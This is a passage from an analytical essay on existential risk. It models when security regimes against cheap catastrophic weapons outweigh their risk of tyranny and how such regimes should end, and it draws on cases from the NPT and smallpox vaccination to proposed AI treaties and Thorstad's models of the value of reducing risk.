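A′ and T′ are the rates at which the risk of attack and the risk of tyranny change as control tightens. Governments should stop tightening control when the next step would increase the risk of tyranny by as much as it would reduce the risk of attack.

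In the running example, a regime that stops 99% of attempts and lapses for five years after every 200 leaves a yearly risk of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ from attack. Suppose it also has a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of becoming a permanent tyranny. This figure is illustrative, but it equals about 1% per century, which is the upper end of 80,000 Hours' estimate and lies between Caplan's general estimate and his estimate for a world with one government. Tyranny would then be a larger risk than attack. Including it raises the total risk to 1.76 × 10⁻⁴ a year and lowers humanity's chance of avoiding both for 10,000 years from 47% to 17%.

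The next table assumes that each tenfold cut in missed attackers adds 5 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of tyranny. It keeps the lapses the same throughout and counts only the risk of tyranny that the regime adds.

| Share of attempts stopped | Yearly risk from attack, per 100,000 | Yearly risk of permanent tyranny, per 100,000 | Total per 100,000 | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 223 | 0 | 223 | 20% |
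| 90% | 27 | 5 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 7.6 | 10 | 17.6 | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 5.7 | 15 | 20.7 | 2.0% |
| 99.99% | 5.5 | 20 | 25.5 | 2.5% |

Raising the share of attempts stopped from 90% to 99% lowers the risk of attack by about 20 in 100,000 and raises the risk of tyranny by 5 in 100,000, so it is worth doing. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% lowers the risk of attack by only 2 in 100,000 and raises the risk of tyranny by another 5. With these inputs, the best regime stops almost exactly 99% of attempts. If better safeguards cut the added risk of tyranny to a tenth, the best regime would stop 99.9%, so good institutional design can make people safer from attackers as well as from their own government.

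The regime in this example is much safer than no regime, even though it is the larger remaining danger. It would be worthwhile unless its risk of permanent tyranny exceeded about 19% per century. But this result depends on the very high starting hazard. If the hazard without a regime were one in 95,000 a year, the lower of the earlier figures based on Righetti's estimates, a regime with a 10⁻⁴ chance of tyranny would make the total risk more than nine times as high. Under the table's assumptions, it would then be best to have no control of this kind.

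The balance also depends on whether the risk of tyranny rises smoothly as control increases. The risk might stay low while officials watch a few laboratories, then jump once they can monitor every political meeting. In that case, the safest policy may be to keep control just below the level where the risk jumps, even if slightly more control would catch many more attackers. Some protections, such as air disinfection, hardly involve this trade-off because they don't give the government information about anyone's opinions.

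Making a regime more durable can be worse than making it stricter. A 10⁻⁴ yearly risk of permanent tyranny could mean that the government turns tyrannical once every 1,000 years on average and that one tyranny in ten becomes permanent, while people escape from the others during lapses. With no lapses, the yearly risk from attack would fall from 7.6 to 2.2 in 100,000. But if every tyranny then became permanent, the risk of permanent tyranny would rise from 10 to 100 in 100,000, and the total risk would be almost six times as high. People would need some other way to remove their rulers while the monitoring continued, such as elections that the rulers could not cancel.

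### What a permanent tyranny would be worth

Adding the two risks together treats permanent tyranny as exactly as bad as extinction, but tyranny could be better than that. Many people under dictatorships have loved their families, enjoyed their work and been glad to be alive. If a future under tyranny were worth half as much as a good future, each chance of tyranny would count as half a chance of extinction, and attacks would again be the larger danger in the running example. The two dangers would be equal if it were worth 24% as much.

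A permanent regime could also be worse than extinction, as 80,000 Hours suggests, if billions of people lived in misery with no hope of escape. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. No government could continue at that rate for long, because unless births replaced the dead, it would have killed about 94% of its people after 40 years. A tyranny that lasted for millennia would have to kill more slowly, but it could treat the living just as cruelly.

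How much this danger matters depends greatly on how long the regime has to last. Suppose the running example's regime is necessary for only a century. It raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 98% but adds a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. Even if tyranny is worse than extinction, the regime is worth having unless tyranny is more than 18 times as far below extinction in value as the good future is above it.

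A regime is far less attractive if it is permanent and its risks never fall. People would avoid both disasters for about 5,700 years on average, compared with about 450 years without a regime, but there would be a 57% chance that tyranny rather than an attack ended that period. Suppose the tyranny then prevented attacks and lasted a million years. It would cancel out the regime's entire benefit if each of those years were just 1% as bad as an ordinary year is good, and would roughly double the benefit if each were 1% as good as an ordinary year. Nobody can predict the quality of life under an unknown government that precisely, so the case for a permanent regime is much more fragile than the case for one that lasts a century.

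## Setting the conditions under which a regime ends

A security regime that is worth having for a century but not for ten thousand years needs a way to end. Its founders can fix an end date, require regular votes to renew it, name a condition that will end it, or plan to reduce it to a standby system.

A fixed end date leaves the decision to the founders, who know the least about how long the danger will last. Suppose researchers will take 30 years on average to close the vulnerability and are equally likely to succeed in any year. A ten-year limit would have a 72% chance of expiring too early. To cut that chance to 5%, the limit would have to be 90 years, and the regime would then outlast the vulnerability by about 60 years on average.

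Regular votes on the law let later legislators use what people have learned since it passed. But if the law expires unless they renew it, a quarrel about something else can end the protection by accident. With a vote every five years and a 95% chance of renewal each time, the regime would have only a 36% chance of lasting a century without a lapse. A law that continues until a majority repeals it would stay in force through such a deadlock.

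A measured condition links the end of a regime to the danger itself. A law might say that home searches stop once air disinfection covers 95% of public buildings. Someone other than the police should measure the coverage, because the police budget depends on the result. The founders also have to choose the right condition decades in advance, and if they choose one that nobody can ever meet, they will have made the regime permanent by mistake.

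A government that puts the system on standby stops watching people but keeps the equipment, and its officials decide when to switch it back on. They might need it again if somebody found a way around the defence and reopened the vulnerability. If rebuilding from nothing took ten years, humanity in the running example would face a 2.2% risk of existential catastrophe in that time, compared with almost none if officials could restart the old system within a week. But if keeping the system added 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of permanent tyranny, it would be worth keeping only if the vulnerability's chance of reopening was above about 1 in 1,100 a year.

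### A rule for stopping

A simple rule is to end the regime when

T > R

where T is the yearly risk that the regime adds, mainly the risk of permanent tyranny, and R is the yearly risk of attack that it still removes.

In the running example, one regime stops 99% of attempts but sometimes lapses. It reduces the yearly risk from attack by 215 in 100,000 and adds an illustrative risk of 10 in 100,000. It should therefore continue until better defences have cut the underlying hazard to about 1/22 of its original level. This would take about 60 years if defences reduced the hazard by 5% a year, or about 300 years at 1% a year.

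Ending this regime ten years too early, with the full hazard still present, would add about 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, while keeping it for ten years after the vulnerability had closed would add only 0.1 points. People should therefore be about 95% sure that the danger has gone before they end the regime, because a 5% chance of the full hazard is roughly as bad as the risk of tyranny from keeping it. This is a reason to avoid early end dates and laws that expire whenever legislators disagree.

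If the danger were much smaller, such as the earlier hazard of one in 95,000 a year, the argument would reverse and automatic expiry would be a useful safeguard.

The rule compares risks for a single year, so it needs adjusting when a decision is hard to reverse. A government that could not rebuild the regime quickly should wait longer before dismantling it. But if people see their rulers gaining the power to cancel elections, they should end the regime sooner, while they still can.

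### Why the benefit is hard to observe

T is hard to estimate, but R has a special problem because it depends on attacks that would have happened without the regime. Fifty years without a successful attack might mean that the police are stopping attackers, that nobody is trying, or that a new defence would defeat any attack.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the danger has gone and a 50% chance that the running example's full hazard remains. If they disbanded the police and 50 years passed without a catastrophe, their confidence that the danger had gone should rise only to 53%, because even with the full hazard there was an 89% chance of getting through those years. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 1,350 years without a catastrophe if the regime had ended, and about 40,000 if it were still working.

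Failed attempts are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more information. If only one serious attempt in ten would succeed, 50 years without any attempt would raise people's confidence from 50% to 75%. However, the police may be the reason nobody tried. They also count the attempts, so a force that wants to keep its powers can report a few angry messages as a foiled plot.

Testing the defence directly avoids some of these problems. Engineers can release a harmless tracer in a building and measure how much of it the air system removes. Governments can also relax one part of the regime at a time. But trying this in one country first is no safer than trying it everywhere if attackers can carry the weapon across the border.

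### A treaty that became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect on 5 March 1970. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The conference could not choose to end the treaty immediately.

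The conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), 175 of the 178 member states attended. They could not agree on a voting procedure, but Canada had collected signatures from more than half of them in favour of indefinite extension. According to another Acronym Institute page, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore asked the states to agree only that this majority existed. On 11 May they made the treaty permanent without a vote.

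*Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995) describes the extension as essential to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, but sets no date for eliminating them and no condition for ending the treaty. The states also adopted stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles, and some later argued that the extension depended on these promises.

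When states without nuclear weapons agreed to a permanent treaty, they gave up the chance to demand progress on disarmament in return for renewing it. But regular renewals might have encouraged governments to prepare weapons in case the next vote failed. Permanence was a reasonable choice if letting the treaty lapse was the more dangerous mistake, as seems likely. It didn't guarantee compliance, since any member could still withdraw.

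### Surveillance powers with an expiry date

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Of the two that remained temporary, Section 215 let investigators obtain business records, and the other let them follow a suspect who kept changing phones ("roving wiretaps"). A third temporary power, from a 2004 law, covered "lone wolf" foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

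Congress renewed these three powers several times, most recently in late 2019, when it extended them to 15 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). But renewal is a weak check if legislators and voters don't know what they are renewing. The press did not reveal until 2013 that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. After a one-day lapse in 2015, Congress restricted bulk collection and extended the powers again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

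In January 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported that it had found no case in which the telephone records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A good renewal process needs this kind of evidence about R, but the report came more than a decade after the original law.

The three powers finally expired in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on wider reforms, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. The House had passed a bill to extend them, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (JD Supra, 2020) says the amended bill would have revived the powers until December 2023. The two chambers never agreed on a text, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the powers as expired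 in April 2024.

The powers lapsed even though large majorities in both chambers wanted to keep them. Investigators could still use them for investigations that had already begun and for offences committed before the deadline. A similar exception would add little to a security regime against a cheap weapon, because the next attacker might be somebody the police had never investigated.

### Smallpox vaccination

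The end of smallpox vaccination depended on a measurable condition. Before declaring a country free of the disease, the World Health Organization required at least two years of active searching that found no cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated and recommended that countries stop routine vaccination.

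Smallpox was unusually easy to measure because it caused a distinctive rash, had no animal host and did not spread for years without symptoms. People planning a biological attack are harder to detect because they show no such visible sign.

The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination earlier, in 1972, using something close to the rule given above. It stopped because the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease. The country had had no smallpox since 1949, but the vaccine killed nine people there in 1968.

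Smallpox vaccination ended on the condition that natural infection had stopped, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold official stocks of the virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them by 30 June 1999, but it postponed the date and later stopped setting one. Soviet defectors have also described a secret programme that produced smallpox as a weapon. Hardly anyone born since 1980 is immune, so the virus could spread much more easily now than when vaccination stopped. The vaccine had also protected people against mpox, a related disease that reached more than 100 countries in 2022.

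Stopping routine smallpox vaccination was still probably right. At about one death per million first vaccinations, vaccinating 130 million babies a year would kill about 130 of them. Even if vaccination prevented an attack that would kill a million people, it would save more lives than it took only if the yearly chance of such an attack were above about 1 in 7,700. Vaccinating only after an outbreak begins would cause far fewer vaccine deaths, and it can still protect people because the vaccine helps when given within a few days of exposure. The United States now keeps enough doses on standby for its whole population, but many poorer countries have no such stockpile.

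### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The committee feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from tumour viruses, might escape and spread. The voluntary pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the committee called for an international conference early the next year to discuss it.

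At the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists replaced most of the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged riskier. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, as evidence grew that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

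Scientists could collect this evidence without taking the risk they feared, by experimenting in sealed laboratories with bacteria that could hardly survive outside. Nobody can test the need for a police regime as safely, because the open question is what people would do without the police.

Most of the people who ended the moratorium wanted to do the experiments, so they had a reason to end it early. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a partial check by halting the riskier work for several months and asking a panel of residents to study it. The panel concluded that the research could continue with some extra precautions. This suggests that the scientists' judgment reflected more than self-interest, although both groups had only a few years of evidence.

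### Proposals to halt or slow AI

Supporters of controls on AI have to decide how the controls would end before most of those controls are in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, and defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

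The draft limits training, the process in which an AI model learns from data. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also requires inspection of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals. They also want an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. A conference would review the treaty every three years, but both the United States and China would have to agree to any amendment, so either could keep the halt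 in place indefinitely. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The alignment condition may be impossible to test during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a good record with weaker systems would still leave serious doubt about stronger ones. The scientists at Asilomar had an easier problem, because they could study the organisms they feared under containment.

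Governments would also have to tighten the controls as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the 10²⁴ limit to 10²² in a little over four years. They would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to one in two and a half years, and to a tenth of a chip, roughly the power of a good home computer, about two years after that. If chip prices also fell by 30% a year, the cost of the chips needed for a given capability would drop from $500,000 to about $6,400 in three years.

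The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well. If this slowed progress to 10% a year, the unmonitored limit would take 29 years to fall to a single chip. A single discovery could still shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either refused, the limits would stay the same while the AI that people could build within them became more capable.

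Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow rather than stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can learn a lot from current ones. He does not explain how anyone would know that a year or two had been enough.

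In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal limits on how quickly AI systems can help build their successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's first voluntary step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

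Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei asked for in September. The longer figure is an upper estimate, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

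A waiting period ends on a fixed date whatever researchers find, unless somebody can extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed law would let a qualified agency do so. It also reports that the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects to the plan, calling the regulator its single point of failure. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and says it will wait longer if its progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory. This ties the delay to a condition, but Anthropic itself judges whether its progress is satisfactory, and it loses money while it waits.

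Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. It can therefore be sensible to end a regime without having achieved safety, if others refuse to join and continuing alone no longer protects anyone.

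### How much five cases can tell us

In the finished cases, the default when people failed to agree often mattered more than the official end date. The American surveillance powers lapsed because they expired automatically, while the smallpox stocks survived because destroying them required agreement. Conditions based on measurement worked best when people could check the danger directly, by searching for patients or doing experiments in sealed laboratories. None of the cases shows that officials can recognize when a police regime has stopped being necessary.

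The sample is small and far from random, since most of the cases are famous, and the AI treaty is only a draft. Three of the regimes ended: smallpox vaccination, the recombinant DNA moratorium and the last temporary PATRIOT Act powers. None of these endings caused a catastrophe, but even in a random sample, three safe endings would be compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63% each time. None of the three regimes was keeping millions of capable people from a weapon that could end civilization. If ending such a regime had killed everyone, nobody would be left to include it in the sample.

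### The long reflection

Ord's Long Reflection, in which a safe humanity would decide what future it wants, would be a transitional period on a much larger scale. In *The Precipice*, he writes that people could act before the reflection was finished, but that they should be confident enough about their broad aims before each step that could permanently shape the future. Settling nearby planets might then be acceptable long before anyone agreed to redesign human nature.

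This sets a condition for ending the period, applied to one decision at a time, but there is no obvious way to measure whether it has been met. People have disagreed about ethics for thousands of years, and whoever decided when they had thought enough could delay everyone else's plans indefinitely. Hanson objects that stopping people from acting too soon would require a powerful world government. The reflection might therefore need its own security regime, even if there were an effective defence against every cheap weapon.

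How long reflection remains worthwhile depends on how safe people are while they reflect. Under the running example's regime, attack and tyranny together carry a risk of 1.7% per century. Another century of reflection would have to improve the expected value of the future by about 1.8% to justify that risk. The first century might easily do that by preventing one terrible mistake, but the fiftieth might not. If people had instead closed their vulnerabilities and faced a total risk of one in a million a year, an improvement of 0.01% per century would be enough.

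## What the answer does to the value of reducing risk now

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century would save everyone alive and give humanity a chance at the centuries that might follow. The value of that chance depends on how dangerous those centuries will be, and therefore on whether the vulnerabilities close.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a series of models to examine the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Thorstad argues that this claim usually conflicts with the belief that existential risk is very high, although many people hold both and assume that they support each other. Thorstad credited the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

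### A future with constant risk

In what Thorstad calls the Simple Model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same existential risk, *r*. Every catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after one. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

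At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century plus the value of the future after it, which together come to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

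f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, because when risk is higher, the same relative cut adds more to the chance of survival, but survival is worth proportionally less. With a risk of 20%, a 10% relative cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*. With a risk of 2%, the same relative cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so both cuts are worth 0.1*v*.

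Pessimism about risk lowers the value of a cut measured in percentage points. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%.

These values are small only compared with the claims Thorstad disputes. For a population of eight billion, 0.1*v* is ten years of life for everybody, or 80 billion life-years. But few people could cut the world's existential risk by 10%. Thorstad considers an action that cuts it by one trillionth. In this model, that is worth about ten months of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

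A security regime would lower the risk in later centuries too. If it cuts the risk by the fraction *f* in every century for ever, the gain is

(f/(1 − f)) × v/r

With a starting risk of 20%, a lasting 10% cut is worth only five ninths of a century. A lasting 90% cut, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries, because it raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 49*v*. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk millions of years from now, and the short lives of past institutions are evidence for his view.

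In the running example, attacks carry a risk of 0.76% per century under a permanent regime with lapses. Starting that regime at once would raise the value of the future by about 127*v*. Including the risk of permanent tyranny brings the total risk to 1.74% per century and cuts the gain to about 52*v*.

A perfect regime that did not last would be worth much less. If it removed all risk for ten centuries and the risk then returned to 20%, the gain would be exactly the ten centuries it lasted.

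### High risk now and low risk later

The time of perils hypothesis changes the calculation because people who survive the dangerous period then have a much better future. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let *r*ₗ be the risk per century afterwards. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

The first term is the gain within the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed *fv*. The second term is the added chance of surviving this century (*fr*), times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safer future.

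The second term is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. This is because each extra century at a risk of 20% removes a fifth of the term, and the safer future is worth roughly *v*/*r*ₗ. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with *r* at 20%, show how much both conditions matter.

| Risk per century afterwards (*r*ₗ) | Two dangerous centuries | Ten dangerous centuries |
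|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* |

With 50 dangerous centuries, the cut in risk is worth about 0.1*v* in all three rows, as in the Simple Model. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend a lot on safety, while the person at risk for a year has about one chance in 10³⁵ and would do better to enjoy the time left.

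Pessimism about the present can make risk reduction more valuable here, unlike in the Simple Model. If two dangerous centuries are followed by very low risk, a 10% cut is worth nearly twice as much when the present risk is 20% as when it is 10%. In general, the second term is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. High risk therefore strengthens the case for acting now if it lasts one or two centuries, but removes most of that case if it lasts fifty.

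### Comparing outcomes in the running example

Suppose the running example's risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries, until people either build the regime or close the vulnerability. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth in each case. As before, the inputs are illustrative.

| What follows the two dangerous centuries | Risk per century afterwards | Value of the future for people who get there | Value of a 10% cut now |
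|---|---|---|---|
| The risk never falls | 20% | 4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Permanent regime with lapses, counting only attacks | 0.76% | 131*v* | 2.1*v* |
| The same regime, counting its own danger | 1.74% | 56*v* | 0.9*v* |
| Vulnerabilities close | 0.01% | 9,999*v* | 160*v* |

The value in the last row depends on the low risk, however people achieve it. A permanent regime with a total risk of 0.01% per century would be worth just as much, but it would have to miss almost nobody and almost never lapse or become a tyranny.

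Improving the chance of the best outcome may do more good than reducing this century's risk. Suppose that humanity is heading for the permanent regime, and that some research programme adds one percentage point to the chance that the vulnerabilities close instead. The difference between the two futures is about 9,870*v*. Humanity has a 64% chance of living to see either of them, so the programme is worth

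0.01 × 0.64 × 9,870v ≈ 63v

That is about 30 times the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the permanent regime would otherwise follow. What happens after this century can therefore matter more than surviving it.

The comparison depends on how likely people already think the vulnerabilities are to close. With a 10% chance of closure, the cut in this century's risk is worth about 18*v*, still much less than an extra percentage point on the chance of closure. The two are equally valuable at a chance of about 39%, and above that the cut is worth more. These values don't account for cost, and a programme that could add a whole percentage point to the chance of closure might cost far more than one that cut this century's risk by a tenth.

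On the same figures, a regime can be much more valuable if it is needed only temporarily. If it protected people during the two dangerous centuries and the vulnerabilities then closed, it would raise the chance of reaching the safe future from 64% to about 98%. That would be worth about 3,400*v*, or about 3,300*v* after counting the regime's own danger. When the vulnerabilities never closed and the regime had to run forever, it was worth only 127*v*, or 52*v* after counting that danger. Temporary protection is worth more because it lets people reach a long safe future, which the regime cannot provide by itself.

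### Even a small chance of safety

Thorstad's low figures hold only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never fall very far. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the best row of the table and 90% to a risk that never falls. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16*v*, nearly all of it from the best row. Even with 1% credence in that row, the cut is worth 1.7*v*, or 17 times the figure in the Simple Model.

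Rethink Priorities, a research organization, quotes Carl Shulman making a version of this reply. He argues that if humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a robustly safe state, its life expectancy is almost as long on a logarithmic scale as if it were certain to get there. For example, halving an expected future of a million years still leaves half a million.

Rethink Priorities thinks it is reasonable to have low credence in one influential form of the time of perils hypothesis, in which AI with the right aims ends the danger from every source. It lists 18 premises that may be necessary for this hypothesis, including that such AI would be capable enough to solve the other existential risks and that the lives of future animals would not be too bad. It doesn't assign a probability to each premise.

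If the 18 premises were independent and each was 90% likely to be true, the story would be 15% likely. At 75% each, it would be 0.6% likely. Multiplying like this can easily mislead, because the premises are probably not independent, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some may be unnecessary. There may also be ways to end the danger without AI. In the running example, even a 0.6% chance of the best outcome would add 0.9*v* to the value of a 10% cut in risk.

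People who reject the time of perils hypothesis also need an argument for what they expect. Our species is about 300,000 years old. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 10²⁹⁰, so anybody who believes the risk is that high today must believe that it rose recently. It could stay high or fall again. Past experience doesn't favour the view that it will stay high, and a constant risk is a simplifying assumption rather than a neutral starting point.

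Thorstad's worry about ever more powerful technology is a real argument for the first possibility. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that produces huge values, also requires the risk to fall by a factor of thousands, soon, and then stay down. Many other paths are possible, including one where the risk keeps returning. If the risk in the best row jumped back to 20% for one century in every twenty, a 10% cut now would be worth 1.6*v* instead of 160*v*. The relevant credence is therefore that the risk will fall and hardly ever rise again, not just that it will fall.

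As with the chance of survival, people should calculate the value separately for each possibility before averaging. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one where the risk is 20% per century forever and one where it is 1% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. A 10% cut is worth 0.1*v* in the first world and 9.9*v* in the second, for an average of 5*v*. Someone who instead averaged the present risks and the values of the later futures, then put those two averages into the formula, would get 47*v*. That calculation combines the first world's high risk with the second world's long future, but neither world has both.

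### Growing value and varying risk

The Simple Model also assumes that every century is equally valuable, although future centuries might have more people and better lives. *High risk, low reward* includes models in which the century *i* centuries from now is worth *i*, *i*² or *i*³ times as much as this one. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is constant in all later centuries.

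| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear (*i*) | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic (*i*²) | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic (*i*³) | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

Growth in the value of future centuries raises the value of reducing risk now much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists, because most of the extra value lies in centuries that pessimists don't expect humanity to reach. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction. Thorstad advises caution about assuming such growth, since demographers' best models project a shrinking population, and growth that begins late adds little if risk is high in the meantime.

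At an existential risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future would be infinite if each century were at least 25% more valuable than the last, which requires growth of only about 0.22% a year. But Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and having a million times as much money does not make a person a million times better off.

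*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, lets both value and risk vary from year to year and counts only extinction. In one worked example, the yearly risk is 0.2229% for the first century, as in the running example, and 0.01% after that, with the world ending after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for only the first five years is worth 28.6 years of life for the whole world.

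The report also compares several paths of risk. The next table gives the value of a much smaller action, which lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is one year of life for today's world.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period, then low | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 |
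| Two dangerous periods, each followed by low risk | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Decaying | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

If value stays constant over time, reducing risk now is about 18 times as valuable with a single dangerous period as it is under constant risk. If value grows cubically, it is about 160,000 times as valuable. The factor is larger with growth because growth adds little value unless people survive long enough to benefit from it.

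A second dangerous century lowers the values by only about a fifth. The earlier calculation seems less hopeful because danger returned every 2,000 years without end, which kept the future short.

Muñoz Morán warns that the results for decaying risk can mislead, depending on the rate of decay and the time horizon, and the calculations stop after 120,000 years. The report proves that, in the growth scenarios it covers, the expected value of the future is finite if the risk settles at any level above zero, but it may not be if the risk falls to zero fast enough. In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 20% per century and falls by 1% a year for ever. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth roughly 110,000*v*.

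The report's other main variable is persistence, or how long an action keeps the risk down. With one dangerous period and constant value, an action that works for 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that works for five. Extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the action's value, because most of the added protection comes after the danger has fallen.

Muñoz Morán hypothesises that few actions will keep risk down for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change. Somebody else might also have done the same thing a few years later, in which case the action only brought the benefit forward. A defence such as clean air in every building might well last longer than a law, but the hypothesis is another reason to doubt a calculation that credits today's founders with everything a regime does over the next ten thousand years.

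### Mistakes in the calculations

Thorstad's later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), argues that many well-known estimates are too high because of how the calculations are set up.

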